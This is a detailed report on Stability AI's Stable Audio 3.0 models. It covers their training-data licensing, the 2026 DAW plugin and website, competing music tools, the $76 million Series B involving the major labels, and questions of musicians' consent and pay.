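The Freesound recordings are the same 472,618 that Stability AI used for Stable Audio Open. They account for 37 per cent of the recordings but only about a quarter of the hours. The company relied on the copyright checks it made for the earlier model, and left out the Free Music Archive tracks.

Medium and Large trained on both sources throughout. The researchers found that sound effects made Small's music less coherent, so they finished training the music version on AudioSparx alone and the effects version on the better Freesound recordings.

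Stability AI's marketing calls all this "fully licensed" data, while its researchers call it "licensed and Creative Commons data" in *Introducing Stable Audio 3 & SAME*. The researchers' wording is better, because "fully licensed" could easily make a reader think that Stability AI had reached a deal with every owner. More than a third of the recordings came from people who had offered their sounds to everyone, in many cases years before anybody was training music models on them. The marketing phrase is still defensible, because a Creative Commons licence is a real licence and CC0 gives even broader permission.

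Neither source is a major label's catalogue, and there is no sign that Stability AI trained these models on recordings from Universal, Sony or Warner, though the Freesound checks could have missed a stray sample. Marshall mentions the Universal and Warner partnerships separately from the new models, and says the company is already using the same design to build its next licensed models for professionals. If the majors' music is being used at all, it is more likely to be in those later models.

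Stability AI says it made further data deals after version 2.0 but does not name the partners. Their music does not appear in the published list for Stable Audio 3.0, where AudioSparx is the only company named as having licensed recordings for the model.

### Who has to pay

The three downloadable models come with Stability AI's Community License, which lets individuals and small businesses use them for free, including commercially, although commercial users have to register. Users own the audio they generate and can sell it, and Stability AI makes no claim to it. However, US copyright protects only human authorship, so a track that the model generated alone may have no copyright.

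The free licence ends when an organisation's annual revenue passes $1 million. Under the licence text reproduced by ScanCode LicenseDB, this includes revenue from every source and from affiliated companies. A mixing studio whose annual revenue rose from $980,000 to $1.02 million, all of it from mixing, would lose the free licence even if it had used Stable Audio for only one shaker part. It would then have to ask for an Enterprise licence, which Stability AI may refuse. A tiny label owned by Universal would presumably need an Enterprise licence from the start because of its parent's revenue.

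Users below the threshold can sell models they have adapted, according to the company's answers quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. They must also accept Google's terms for T5Gemma, the component that turns written prompts into numbers.

Stability AI promises enterprise customers legal protection if somebody sues over the models, but it makes no such promise to free users. The researchers wrote that artists and developers could use Stable Audio 3 "without legal concerns". The risk does look low, but a musician who releases a track under the free licence would have to defend it herself if she were sued.

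### When a rights holder wants to withdraw

Most owners of the current training data have little power to withdraw it. They cannot revoke Creative Commons licences for people who already have the recordings, and the AudioSparx contract that led to Jerry Anders's defeat in court was also irrevocable. A major label negotiating a licence could ask for the right to withdraw its recordings, but that right might be of little use once people have downloaded a model trained on them.

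If an owner withdrew its recordings, Stability AI could leave them out of its next model. It could also retrain Large, replace the version on its own servers, and require by contract that customers who run Large themselves update their copies. It has no such control over Medium, whose page recorded 61,606 downloads in one month, although some were probably repeat downloads by the same people.

Stability AI asks people to log in and accept its terms before downloading Medium, but copies are available elsewhere. In *SA3 Variations*, maxgraf offers converted versions of the Stable Audio 3 models for a Windows app, so that its users can skip that step. Hugging Face's *Stable Audio 3 Medium* page shows that another user has posted a copy of Medium.

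The company can revoke the licence of a user who breaks its terms, according to ConductAtlas' *Stability AI Model License*. That would not help a composer who had changed her mind, because the people using the model would not have broken the terms. Marshall's announcement does not specify whether the next models for professionals will have open weights, which matters to any label that wants to be able to leave.

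## Software for music professionals and its competitors in 2026

On 18 August 2026, three months after releasing the Stable Audio 3.0 models, Stability AI launched early betas of a plugin for digital audio workstations (DAWs) and a rebuilt StableAudio.com, giving musicians two new ways to use the models. Until then, one way to run the models at home was ComfyUI, a program for chaining AI tools together. Dubspot thought its ready-made templates were simple enough for producers who had never written code, but producers still had to import each result into their DAW.

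### What the plugin does

The plugin loads as an instrument, in the same slot as a software piano. The producer types a description and chooses a length of up to about six minutes, and the model generates audio at the song's tempo. She can save several takes and compare them, according to Stability AI's *Sharing a new way to work with Stable Audio*. The audio then sits on the timeline, where she can cut it or add effects as with any other recording.

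The first version left out a good deal, as Stability AI's *Stable Audio DAW Plugin Guide* makes clear:

| | Available at launch | Promised for later |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | Macs | Windows |
| DAWs | Logic Pro, Ableton Live, Cubase, Reaper | Pro Tools |
| Input | Written descriptions | Existing recordings, including replacing a section |

The wait for Pro Tools support is a serious drawback because many professional studios depend on the program. Dubspot's *Stable Audio Plugin* (2026) notes that StableAudio.com already listed Pro Tools as supported. But Pro Tools needs plugins in the AAX format, which Stability AI was still promising for later, so the listing was probably premature.

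Medium and a sound effects model run on the producer's own Mac, while Large runs on Stability AI's servers and needs an account. Local processing suits a studio with no internet connection, or a producer who wants to keep an unreleased project off the network. Using Medium instead of Large may sacrifice little quality, since listeners in Stability AI's own tests rated the two about equally. It may be slower, but Stability AI's researchers published no timings for Medium on a Mac.

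Users pay for Large with credits, which they can also spend on the website. Dubspot found no dollar price in the launch materials for the plugin or for credits. Stability AI doesn't limit downloads, which is simpler than Suno's monthly allowance.

### From a prompt to a guitar part

Suppose a producer has recorded a singer in Logic Pro, at 96 beats per minute in D minor, and wants a guitar part for the bridge. The bridge has 16 bars and lasts 40 seconds. The quickest method is to open the plugin, ask for "TrackType: Instrument, muted electric guitar, slow soul, D minor" and set the length to 40 seconds. If she likes everything except four bars, however, the launch version of the plugin can't regenerate just those bars. The website can:

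1. She attaches a rough mix of her song so that the software can detect its tempo and key. This works only in multi-track mode, in which an AI agent plans an arrangement and the model generates each instrument on its own track. Stability AI calls the mode experimental.
2. She asks for slow soul with muted guitar, round bass and brushed drums. The preset lengths jump from 30 seconds to a minute, so she chooses a minute. This costs 6 credits.
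3. She listens to the guitar alone and finds four bars too busy. She selects those ten seconds and has the model replace them on the guitar track, for 4 credits. The bass and drums stay as they were.
4. She downloads the tracks as separate files, puts the guitar into Logic Pro and trims it to 40 seconds.

The session costs 10 credits at the rates in Stability AI's *How to use Stable Audio*. Only new audio costs credits, so changing the volume, adding effects, reversing a passage and exporting are free.

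Separate tracks also let her change the bass line and keep the drums, which inpainting can't do in a finished mix.

The guitar may not fit her song very well, because the software takes only the tempo and key from her rough mix, not the chords. If the singer's melody moves to a B-flat major chord while the guitar stays on D minor, the two may clash, and she'll have to try again or cut the bars that don't work. Parts she adds later should fit the generated guitar better, since the model uses the tracks already in the session.

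Replacing four bars can also give poor results. Stability AI's *Stable Audio 3.0 Prompt Guide* warns that the model may ignore the prompt if the selected passage is short compared with the rest of the audio. The company suggests regenerating a longer passage first, then refining a smaller part of it.

The website also has a chat assistant, which Stability AI calls "the producer". Users can ask it for colder sounds or a later build-up. It may answer or start generating, so a casual comment that the drums are too busy could use 4 credits.

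A session holds four active tracks. A user who wants a fifth part has to erase a track or merge two, and can undo a merge for only an hour. Dubspot concluded that "four tracks and a chat box are a sketchbook", which seems fair for a website meant mainly for trying out ideas. But Dubspot relied on Stability AI's own pages and had not installed the plugin, so it could not report on the sound or how well the tempo matching worked.

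### Humming a melody or beatboxing a rhythm

There is no sign that, by early December 2026, Stability AI had released the humming and beatboxing update that 24matins reported in October.

Users can already do something similar by giving the model a recording to change. In the prompt guide, Stability AI turns a beatbox recording into a lo-fi hip-hop beat and a violin solo into an electric guitar. The user sets a noise level, which controls how much the recording changes. The company suggests values from 0.3, which changes almost nothing, to 0.9, which changes a great deal. It used 0.5 for the beatboxing and 0.82 for the violin.

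If this setting is the proportion of noise *t* in the formula given earlier for Stability AI's 2025 model, its effect is easy to calculate. Take a number in the compressed recording that equals 0.8, and mix it with a random number of −0.4:

- At 0.5, the result is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0.2.
- At 0.82, the result is 0.18 × 0.8 + 0.82 × (−0.4) ≈ −0.18.

This creates a problem for someone who hums a tune and wants to hear it on guitar. A low setting preserves the tune but also the sound of humming, while a high setting may produce what sounds like a real guitar playing a different tune. A purpose-built control could measure the pitch and timing of the humming and give the model only that information. Stability AI hasn't explained whether its update will work this way.

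When Stable Audio 2.0 introduced this kind of input in 2024, MusicRadar's *Stability AI's music generator can now edit and transform your samples* suggested that it would be especially useful in a plugin. Stability AI launched its plugin more than two years later without this feature. The update may therefore mainly move an existing function to where musicians would use it.

### Ethan Kaplan arrives and Julian Parker leaves

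Ethan Kaplan is in charge of Stability AI's products for professional musicians. eWeek's *Stability AI Releases Stable Audio 3.0 for Longer AI Songs* reported his arrival when the models came out in May 2026. He had been chief digital officer at the guitar maker Fender and at Universal Audio, which makes recording equipment and plugins (and is separate from Universal Music). Fender and Universal Audio both sell to musicians, so his experience is relevant to Stability AI, which has mostly sold AI models to developers and businesses.

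The same month, Stability AI lost Julian Parker, one of its senior audio researchers. Sean Parker, the executive chairman, is a different person and remains at the company. Julian Parker had worked on the main Stable Audio models since version 2.0, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Stability AI’s Julian Parker, a key researcher behind Stable Audio*. He was first author of the paper on the autoencoder in version 3.0. On 22 May, two days after the release, he announced that he had joined Spotify's "artist-first AI" project. He is now a staff research scientist there, according to Music Week's *Spotify hires Julian Parker from Stability AI for artist-first AI team* (2026).

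Spotify's first big product from that project will let paying subscribers make covers and remixes of songs by participating artists. Spotify plans to launch it in early 2027 and is considering a price of $4 to $5 a month, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify plans Q1 2027 launch for AI covers and remixes tool* (2026). The product is for fans rather than professionals, so it will not compete directly with the Stable Audio plugin.

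His departure is still a loss, because his work on compression helps make the models fast. But when he left, he thanked Zach Evans, Jordi Pons and several other researchers, among other colleagues, so most of the team that built Stable Audio 3.0 appears to have stayed at least until then.

### Competing tools

Because Stable Audio can't sing words, a songwriter who needs a demo to send to a singer would do better with Suno, and a producer who wants a vocal phrase to chop up has other choices too:

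| Product | Where musicians use it | Vocals | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Audio | Mac plugin and website | No intelligible words | Beta |
| Suno Studio | Website | Songs with lyrics | Part of Suno's Premier subscription |
| Waves ILLUGEN 2.5 | Plugin for any DAW | Vocal samples | Released |
| Google Flow Music | Website | Songs with lyrics | Available |

Suno Studio is a DAW that runs in a web browser. According to Suno's *Improvements to Studio* (2026), an update on 8 October 2026 let users shape a clip's fade-in or fade-out and drag the clip to stretch it to a different tempo. Suno also improved how the software detects the first beat in a generated clip, so that users would have less lining up to do by hand. Lining up clips is a common annoyance with generated music, because a clip can have the right tempo and still start slightly before or after the beat. A producer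 who works in Logic Pro has to export her audio from Suno Studio, whereas the Stable Audio plugin generates it inside Logic Pro.

Suno has more than 2 million paying subscribers, but that total doesn't show how many are professionals or use Studio. In June the company announced Spark, an incubator for independent musicians. Its terms require participants to promote Suno and never criticise it, according to Stereogum's *$5.4B AI Music Company Suno Announces Indie Incubator* (2026), so their praise will be poor evidence of what working musicians think of the product.

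The closest competitor to Stability AI's plugin is the plugin version of ILLUGEN from Waves, an established maker of audio plugins. Released on 9 November 2026, it generates samples from written descriptions and matches them to a project's tempo and key, according to Sonicstate's *Waves Releases ILLUGEN 2.5* (2026). Stability AI advertises only tempo matching for its plugin, so producers have to name the key in the prompt. In an outside test, Stable Audio 3.0 often missed the less common keys. Waves has also worked with Steinberg to build ILLUGEN into Cubase 16, where it can automatically follow the open project's tempo and key. Stability AI has announced no comparable agreement with a DAW maker.

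Google has more money than any of these companies but has had less success with musicians so far. In July 2026 it added Lyria 3.5, a model with more expressive vocals and control over tempo and length, to its Flow Music service. Pearl (2026) wrote in *Help! I Generated a Song With Google's New Music Model* that Flow Music "hasn’t really set the world on fire with its popularity". In October Google took a different approach to professionals by letting users describe an instrument or effect in words, have Flow Music build it, and export it as a plugin for their DAW, as Synthtopia's *Google Wants You To Vibe Code Audio Plugins* (2026) reports. A producer could ask for an echo that gets darker with every repeat and then use it on her own recordings.

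Udio and Klay are weaker competitors for this kind of work. Neither had launched its licensed service by September 2026, and Udio keeps tracks on its platform, which rules it out for a producer who needs to finish them elsewhere. ElevenLabs, Universal's other partner for artists' tools, is a more direct threat because its music model can generate vocals.

Splice, which sells samples to producers, uses AI mainly to help them find and arrange recordings made by people. Its new DAW, Splice Create, comes with more than three million licensed sounds, according to Synthtopia's *Splice Create Combines A Full DAW With Integrated Sound Library & AI Assistance* (2026). Users can speak or type commands to find a sound or group the drum tracks. Splice Create was in beta on the Mac in November. A producer who needs a shaker loop can choose one of these recordings in seconds and know that a person played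 it, so Stable Audio is worth using only if it is quicker or makes a loop that fits the song better.

Licensed training data distinguishes Stability AI less clearly now that Suno also describes its models as licensed. McEvoy (2026), in *Guilt-free AI?*, describes music AI companies talking about ethics and transparency amid a "mounting backlash", and asks how customers can know which ones to trust. Stability AI answers this well for version 3.0 by naming its two sources of recordings. But most producers will probably choose a tool by how it sounds and how well it fits their work, provided they can legally release the results.

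### Akkaraju's one-year forecast

On 29 September 2026, six weeks after the plugin's release, Akkaraju predicted that Stability AI's tools would be essential to making all music within a year. He told the same audience that he found it "incomprehensible creating creator tools without creators", according to Cheng. Consulting musicians may well improve the tools, but it doesn't show that people will come to depend on them.

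There are no public figures for how many people use the plugin or StableAudio.com, and no known survey of how many producers use Stable Audio. The closest measure is Medium's 61,606 downloads in one month, which includes people who were just curious and leaves out anyone who uses only the website.

There is better evidence that some professionals use some kind of AI. In his 2026 podcast series *Light Box*, Phillips interviews hit songwriters and producers who use AI tools and say that many of their colleagues do so secretly. If they are right, even a good survey would undercount AI use. But Phillips went looking for such people, and their belief that everyone is doing it is only an impression. He also interviewed the guitarist Marc Ribot, who calls Suno and Udio plagiarism machines. Songwriters' secret use of Suno is also not evidence for Stability AI's forecast.

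Ableton, by contrast, evidently thinks it can sell professionals a new DAW without a music generator. The public beta of Live 13, the next major version of its DAW, came out in November 2026 with a new step sequencer and drum synthesiser. Kirn (2026), in *Ableton Live 13 hands-on*, wrote that some readers would be glad to find "no mention of AI". The finished version is due in early 2027, according to Vermeer (2026), in *Ableton Announces Live 13 With Step Sequencer, ARA 2 and No AI*, so it will be on sale for much of Akkaraju's year. Ableton does not object to automation in general, since Sound On Sound reported that Live 12.3 can separate a finished recording into its parts, a task that normally relies on machine learning. Ableton's users can also install the Stable Audio plugin themselves.

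Taken literally, the forecast is almost certainly wrong, because a singer with a guitar and a microphone won't need Stability AI in September 2027, and neither will an orchestra. A weaker version, that many producers will regularly use generated parts by then, is quite plausible. To benefit, Stability AI needs to deliver the Windows and Pro Tools versions it has promised, for which its plugin guide gave no dates. It could also reach musicians through other companies, which can build the downloadable models into their own software, though larger ones would have to pay for a licence. But even producers who come to depend on generated drums and guitars could get them from Waves or Suno, so Stability AI's tools would still not be essential.

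## The $76 million round and the plan described in October 2026

On 25 August 2026, a week after releasing the plugin, Stability AI said it had raised $76 million for product development through a Series B, a later round of selling new shares to investors. It named eleven buyers, including all three majors. Paine wrote in *Stability AI secures $76m in new funding* that the company is believed to be the first AI company to sell shares directly to all three in one round.

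### Who bought the shares

In its announcement, Stability AI listed its new investors, the earlier investors who were buying again, and its other backers:

| | Companies and funds | Individuals |
|---|---|---|
| New investors | Universal, Sony, Warner, Electronic Arts, AMD Ventures, Pacific Alliance Ventures | None named |
| Earlier investors buying again | Coatue, Greycroft, Kadmos Capital | Sean Parker, Eric Schmidt |
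| Other backers, not named as buyers in this round | Lightspeed, Mantis Capital, Sound Ventures, WPP | James Cameron, Prem Akkaraju, Kevin Mayer, Mark Burnett, Patrick Whitesell, Robert Nelsen |

Thomas Laffont, a co-founder of Coatue, joined the board. Coatue had already returned to the board after the 2024 rescue, so Laffont may have replaced a more junior colleague. The company named four other directors: Parker, Akkaraju, Cameron and Dana Settle, a co-founder of Greycroft. None of the five represents a music company. The majors may still have some influence, because investment contracts often let a shareholder see the accounts or send an observer to board meetings. Stability AI has not published the terms.

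Stability AI also did not disclose a valuation, as The Next Web pointed out, so outsiders cannot work out what fraction of the company the new investors own. If the shares sold in August valued the company at $1 billion, the eleven buyers together got 7.6 per cent of it. At $400 million, they got 19 per cent. Companies like to publicise a valuation that has gone up, so the omission is weak evidence that Stability AI's may not have risen much above the $1 billion of 2022.

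The company said it would spend the money on its creative tools, applied research and its professional services arm. It did not say how much would go to each, or how much to music.

### Two mistakes in the coverage

Some reports credited the majors with the whole $76 million, though eight other buyers also contributed. Nehrkorn (2026) did so in the headline *Stability AI holt 76 Millionen Dollar von Universal, Sony und Warner* ("Stability AI gets 76 million dollars from Universal, Sony and Warner"). 24matins did the same in its opening summary, but later wrote only that the three were among the backers. Stability AI has not disclosed enough to show whether each major paid, for example, $1 million or $20 million.

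The other mistake was to describe the majors as leading the round, as Kitson did. A lead investor negotiates the price and terms, and the others then decide whether to join. Stability AI did not name a lead investor. Lead investors often receive a board seat, and the only new director came from Coatue, so Coatue is more likely to have led the round than any record company.

### What Parker and Akkaraju said

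Parker and Akkaraju publicly explained the plan over the next six weeks. Akkaraju spoke first, at the September conference where he made his one-year forecast. He argued for building tools with creators. He also said that his background in media gives Stability AI an advantage with Hollywood, Cheng reported.

In his early October interview with The Information, Parker called his younger self an outlaw renegade. According to 24matins, he also acknowledged that asking for forgiveness afterwards had not worked very well the first time. His remark fairly describes Napster's offer to pay the record companies after the appeals ruling.

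Before Parker arrived, Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion on images without permission. His promise to work within the rules this time can only apply to music, because the company he chairs still needs judges to accept its use of those images.

His commercial aim is for Stability AI to make the standard tools of the music profession. 24matins described an offer meant to serve the industry's practical needs rather than just produce a few sounds on request. Pro Tools is something like a standard in recording studios. A studio in Nashville can send a session to one in London and expect it to open there, so both have a reason to keep paying for the program even if a rival is better in some respects. Stable Audio doesn't yet have this advantage. It exports ordinary audio files, so a producer can switch to another generator without inconveniencing her collaborators.

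In Music Business Worldwide's *Universal, Sony, Warner join $76M funding round in Stability AI*, the company argues that AI designed around artists will succeed only if a licensed platform is better to use than an unlicensed one. The Next Web read this as a concession that unlicensed tools already work well enough for people to use them. Stability AI's listening tests did not include Suno or Udio, so they cannot show whether the company has met that standard.

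### Whether the majors also licensed their catalogues

24matins reported that the majors granted licences to train on their catalogues as part of the August deal. If that is correct, Stability AI could train its next models on some of the most successful recordings ever made. Otherwise, it would still have to use music from other rights holders, even though some of its shareholders have enormous catalogues.

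The report misstates who paid the $76 million, and it also appears to put events in the wrong order. It says that Stability AI has launched three new audio models and a music editing program since the round. These are almost certainly the three downloadable Stable Audio 3.0 models, released in May, and either the plugin or the rebuilt website, released a week before the announcement. A writer who made that error could also have confused the investment with the partnerships of 2025, or with the licences that the majors gave to other AI companies.

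Stability AI and its lawyers, who are among those best placed to know about a licence, did not mention one. Morrison Foerster's *MoFo Advises Stability AI on $76 Million Series B Funding Round* lists the three majors as investors. Music Business Worldwide and Paine did not report any training licences either, although their music industry readers would consider licences from all three majors bigger news than the shares.

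Universal's own wording supports Manatt, which distinguished the 2025 agreement between Universal and Stability AI from Universal's licence to Udio. *Copyright's witching hour strikes as Universal Music Group announce licensing agreements*, a post on the legal blog IPKat, is some evidence on the other side because it describes the Stability AI agreement as a licensing deal, but it does not distinguish the two agreements.

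Kyncl's staff note carries more weight because he runs Warner and wrote it two weeks after the round. Axios reported that he expected remix services from Stability AI and others. These services would need a licence for the recordings, but not necessarily one for training, because a remix service can alter a recording stored on its servers without using it to build a model. Venable's *From Litigation to Deals* (2026) similarly warns that permission to use a performer's voice or likeness in one product does not necessarily extend to training an AI model.

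All three majors own shares in Stability AI, Universal and Warner have development partnerships with it, and the published training data for Stable Audio 3.0 does not include a major's catalogue. The August deal probably did not include a general training licence from all three. A narrower licence, such as one from Warner for a trial with a few willing artists, is quite possible, and the companies would have less reason to announce it.

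The majors also often keep the separate tracks from a recording session, with the singer on one, the bass on another and the drums on several more. These might be more useful to a toolmaker than the finished hits. A model that can change one instrument in a finished mix usually needs such recordings for its training, so licensing 10,000 multitrack sessions could improve the plugin more than licensing 100,000 finished songs. The sessions would also be harder to license, because they include unused takes and mistakes that artists never expected anybody to hear.

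### How far the company has turned to music

Stability AI describes itself as making products for professionals in "music, gaming, and entertainment", and it intends to spend the new money on all three. 24matins went too far when it wrote that music is becoming the company's real field of activity.

Stability AI's partnership with Electronic Arts is the clearest reason to doubt that music has taken over the company's business. The partnership covers materials and 3D environments for games. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, treats it as an extension of Stability AI's business into developing products jointly with customers. The Next Web reported that a Saudi-led group had bought Electronic Arts three weeks before the Series B, in the largest leveraged buyout ever, and had left it with substantial debt. That debt gives the publisher a new reason to want cheaper ways of making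 games, but it could also limit what the publisher spends on outside suppliers.

The board members and earlier investors come mainly from film and television. Cameron directs films, Burnett produces television, Mayer used to run Disney's streaming business and Whitesell is a talent agent. No board member comes from a record company, a music publisher or a maker of musical equipment.

Music has nevertheless become a much higher priority for the company. In December 2024, Akkaraju left it out when he described the complete set of production tools he wanted to build. By August 2026 it came first, and Stable Audio was the only product the company highlighted in its funding announcement. The company had also hired Ethan Kaplan, whose background in musical equipment suits a plan to sell tools. Suno and ElevenLabs were also hiring from the music industry, as Music Business Worldwide noted, but they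 chose people from the licensing side. Suno's new chief commercial officer, Jeremy Sirota, had run Merlin, and ElevenLabs recruited Derek Cournoyer from the publisher Kobalt.

Stability AI has not published its revenue or spending by field, so the balance between fields is uncertain. Music is probably now its most visible product for individual professionals, while games companies and advertisers probably remain important customers for custom work.

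### What each side gets from the investment

The endorsement of Universal and Warner may be more valuable to Stability AI than their money. A record company's lawyers are likely to be suspicious of any AI tool a producer wants to use on an album, but they can approve it more easily if their own employer owns part of the company that makes it. Universal and Warner can also introduce Stability AI to working producers, who will find faults that researchers miss.

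The majors get a possible profit, an early view of the technology and an alternative supplier. Universal is negotiating with, suing or working with several AI music companies, and any of them will find it harder to demand a high price if Universal can turn to a company it partly owns.

None of this cost the majors much. Universal raised about $467 million from selling Spotify shares in the first half of 2026, so paying for the entire Series B would have taken only about a sixth of that money. RouteNote, which distributes music for independent artists, called the investment a "significant endorsement" of Stability AI's approach to generative music. But the endorsement was cheap, and a company can sensibly put a few million dollars into a plan it expects to fail if the reward for success is large enough.

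Joint ownership also gives Stability AI the neutrality among the majors that it needs if it hopes to supply the whole profession. If Universal alone owned shares, a Sony producer who paid for the plugin would be helping a competitor, and Sony might reasonably tell its staff to use something else. Because all three majors own shares, none of them has that particular reason to stay away.

### Three competitors with one supplier

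The same arrangement gives each major a reason to let the others go first. The percentages here are invented, since the real ones are secret. If each major owns 3 per cent of Stability AI, and Universal contributes recordings that make the company worth $100 million more, the gain in share value is divided like this:

| Shareholder | Contributes recordings? | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | Yes | $3 million |
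| Sony | No | $3 million |
| Warner | No | $3 million |
| Everyone else | No | $91 million |

Universal would give away most of the benefit, including $6 million to its two main competitors, so it would want a proper fee for its recordings whether or not it owned shares. This may help explain why the majors could invest together without licensing their catalogues together.

Keeping secrets is another difficulty. A Universal producer who tests the plugin on an unreleased single is showing the single to a company that also works with Warner and has Sony as a shareholder. If Universal's staff keep asking for better Spanish-language percussion, those requests could also let a competitor guess where Universal intends to spend money. Stability AI can keep separate teams and promise confidentiality, and a cautious label can run Medium on its own computers.

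The majors may also disagree about the product. Universal and Warner have already taken different positions on whether fans may download the AI songs they make. That dispute shouldn't arise over a plugin for professionals, but it could if Stability AI builds the remix service that Kyncl described. Tighter limits on downloads might make that service more attractive to Universal's artists but less interesting to fans.

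In such a dispute the venture investors could have more influence than any music company, because Coatue and Greycroft have directors on the board. The investors will eventually want to sell their shares at a profit, and the highest bidder might be one of the majors. The other two would then depend on a competitor for a tool that their producers used every day. Sony and Warner could protect themselves with a contractual right to block such a sale, or by making sure that their producers can work without the plugin. If all three majors make sure of that, Stability AI will never become the standard that Parker wants.

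### Independent labels and competition law

Independent musicians complain instead that nobody offered them a share. Making Scene's *The Labels Aren’t Fighting AI. They’re Buying Into It* argues that the established companies never objected to AI as such and became friendlier to it once they could control it, license it and make money from it. The article's title continues with a question about where the independent artist's equity is.

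The major labels do not control Stability AI, since they bought less than $76 million of its shares and have no named director. Who holds equity is a stronger concern. Independent labels had a stake in Spotify through Merlin, but Stability AI named no equivalent investor. It also did not list among its investors AudioSparx, whose library supplied most of the music behind Stable Audio 3.0.

There is no evidence that the major labels receive better prices, earlier access to new features or a say in which other labels can use them. If they did, independent labels would have more reason to worry. Independent labels can download the same three models as anybody else, but Stability AI could more easily restrict Large and any future models for professionals, because customers depend on the company for access.

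Competition authorities have looked at jointly owned music companies before. In 2001 the major record companies of the time launched two online services to replace Napster. Universal and Sony owned Pressplay, while Warner, BMG and EMI held shares in MusicNet. The US Department of Justice investigated whether the companies were using these ventures to hold back independent services. It closed the case in December 2003 after finding no evidence of harm to competition or consumers.

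The majors' position at Stability AI looks less troubling than that. They almost certainly own only a minority of the company, which makes software rather than selling their recordings to the public. US law generally requires a buyer to notify the authorities in advance only when its holding is worth well over $100 million, so a new investor in a $76 million round would not ordinarily have had to file. The authorities can still investigate smaller purchases.

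The greater legal danger would come from what the majors did as shareholders. If they used Stability AI to agree on a minimum price for training licences, that would be price-fixing, even though they own part of the customer. They could also break the law by agreeing to withhold their music from Suno to help a company they partly own. Each is free to refuse Suno separately, and Warner's decision to license its music to Suno is good evidence that the three are not acting together.

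The major music companies can cooperate openly on lawsuits, which is usually legal. Within four days of the Series B announcement, Sony's and Warner's publishing companies jointly sued Anthropic, the AI company behind Claude. They accused it of one of the "most blatant ongoing thefts of intellectual property in history", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell sue Anthropic in multi-billion dollar lawsuit* (2026). RouteNote found the contrast between the majors' investment in Stability AI and their attacks on other AI companies interesting. The contrast is sharper because Stability AI, in which Sony and Warner now own shares, is defending the unlicensed training of its own image models.

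## Consent and pay for musicians

If a major record company licenses recordings to Stability AI, the two companies can usually sign the contract without the consent of the singer, the songwriter or the drummer. Musicians and record companies agree that AI companies should ask permission before they train on music, but they disagree about whether a record company should ask its musicians before licensing their recordings.

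### When a label can license a recording without asking

An artist who doesn't own her recordings has a say in how they are used only if her contract gives her one, and that contract may be decades old. A label that licenses recordings from the artist can use them only as the licence allows.

Recording contracts signed in 1994 were not written with AI training in mind, so a singer and her label have to argue from wording meant for other uses. If she let the label use her recordings "in any manner now known or later invented", the label would say that this covers training, and a US court might well agree. The judge in Jerry Anders's case applied similarly broad wording to Stable Audio, which did not exist when Anders signed. But if her contract only lets the label "manufacture, advertise and sell records", training is hard to fit under any of those verbs. If it requires her approval before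 the label licenses a song to an advertiser, her lawyer could argue that training requires approval too.

The wording of an old contract can also affect what an artist earns. The producers who first signed Eminem had a contract that paid them 12 to 20 per cent on records sold and 50 per cent on recordings licensed to others. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit held that iTunes downloads counted as licensed recordings. An artist with similar terms could claim half of her recordings' share of an AI licence fee, if she can find out what that share is.

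Using a musician's voice raises a separate question of consent. The Trichordist's *Human Made, Human Paid* (2026), a post on an artists' rights blog, argues that owning a recording does not give a label the performer's right of publicity, the right to control commercial use of one's identity. But in interviews republished by the radio station WSTW, a veteran manager said that major-label deals generally make the label the exclusive holder of an artist's name, likeness and voice while the deal lasts. A source at a major label said the company has had such rights in some countries for years, but would not license a voice without the artist's agreement because that would be bad business.

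SAG-AFTRA, the singers' union, has a contract that requires a label to get specific written consent, in a separate document, before it releases a recording with a digital copy of an artist's voice (*A.I. for Sound Recordings*, 2025). This rule would not help a singer whose albums were used to train Stable Audio, because the model can't generate singing and so can't copy the singer's voice.

Newer contracts increasingly address AI training directly. Music AI Partners' *AI Clauses Are the New 360 Deals* (2026), a weak source relaying a Billboard report, describes terms that a Sony-owned label in Germany offered a producer in March. The terms would have given the label "unlimited, exclusive rights" to use the recording in generative AI, including for training.

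### The session musicians' lawsuit

Session players usually take a fee and own no part of the recording, so when the American Federation of Musicians (AFM) sued Universal and Warner in June 2026, it relied on its labour agreement with the record companies. Article 21(a) of the agreement requires a label to notify the union and negotiate payment when it puts a recording to a "new use" (Houghton, 2026, *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts*). The AFM says that licensing recordings to Suno and Udio for training was a new use.

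The labels asked the court in August to dismiss the case. They argue that the article sets no rate for AI, so the union should raise the matter in contract talks. The union had anticipated this argument, according to Complete Music Update (2026). It says that if the article has to refer to an existing agreement, the ones for streaming or for music in videos would suffice, and that a judge should not dismiss a case because a clause is ambiguous. The union's second argument looks stronger at this stage, since a court ordinarily needs evidence of what the two sides meant.

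Judge Edgardo Ramos was still considering the motion in mid-September. If he lets the case continue, Universal and Warner may have to disclose their AI licences and which recordings they handed over. Contract talks with all three majors were due to resume on 3 November. Universal had said in June that it wanted to settle the matter by negotiation, and Warner had said it was disappointed, according to Nyheter24's *Musikjättar stäms över AI-pengar* (2026).

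The suit does not involve Stability AI, but its outcome could affect any licence the company seeks for the separate tracks from old recording sessions, because session musicians played on many of those tracks.

### What the majors have promised

Lucian Grainge, Universal's chief executive, told his staff in October 2025 that the company would not license a model that uses an artist's voice or builds new songs from their existing ones without their consent. Complete Music Update's *Lucian Grainge says artist consent will be sought on AI deals* (2025) points out that Universal's lawyers would expect to need consent in these cases anyway. Imitating a voice may breach publicity rights, and most publishing contracts require the songwriter's approval for an adaptation.

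Robert Kyncl set out Warner's opt-in policy the next month in a blog post quoted by Music Business Worldwide. The policy likewise covers names, likenesses and voices in new AI songs. Kyncl also said that Warner would only deal with companies that commit to licensed models.

Much less is public about Sony's position. According to Complete Music Update's *As majors sign more and more AI deals, creator organisations come together* (2026), all three majors have a general policy of seeking consent for voice clones and remixes but not for training.

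Planet Money's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026) describes a more generous policy, in which Universal lets artists opt in or out of AI training. The two accounts could both be right if Universal offers the choice only for particular services, or if it includes artists by default and lets them opt out. EMMA's *Artists And Songwriters Must Not Be Pressured Into AI Deals*, an open letter organised by European music managers, says that major labels and publishers are sending artists letters that opt them in automatically, "with little actual choice offered". Artists who can opt out by replying have some choice, but only if they see the letter.

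The clearest promises therefore cover voice cloning and the reworking of recognisable songs, the uses that matter least to Stable Audio. They may not apply to a guitarist whose albums help the model generate guitar parts, because he has no vocals to clone and the model may never rework a recognisable song of his.

### Licence fees, settlements and shares

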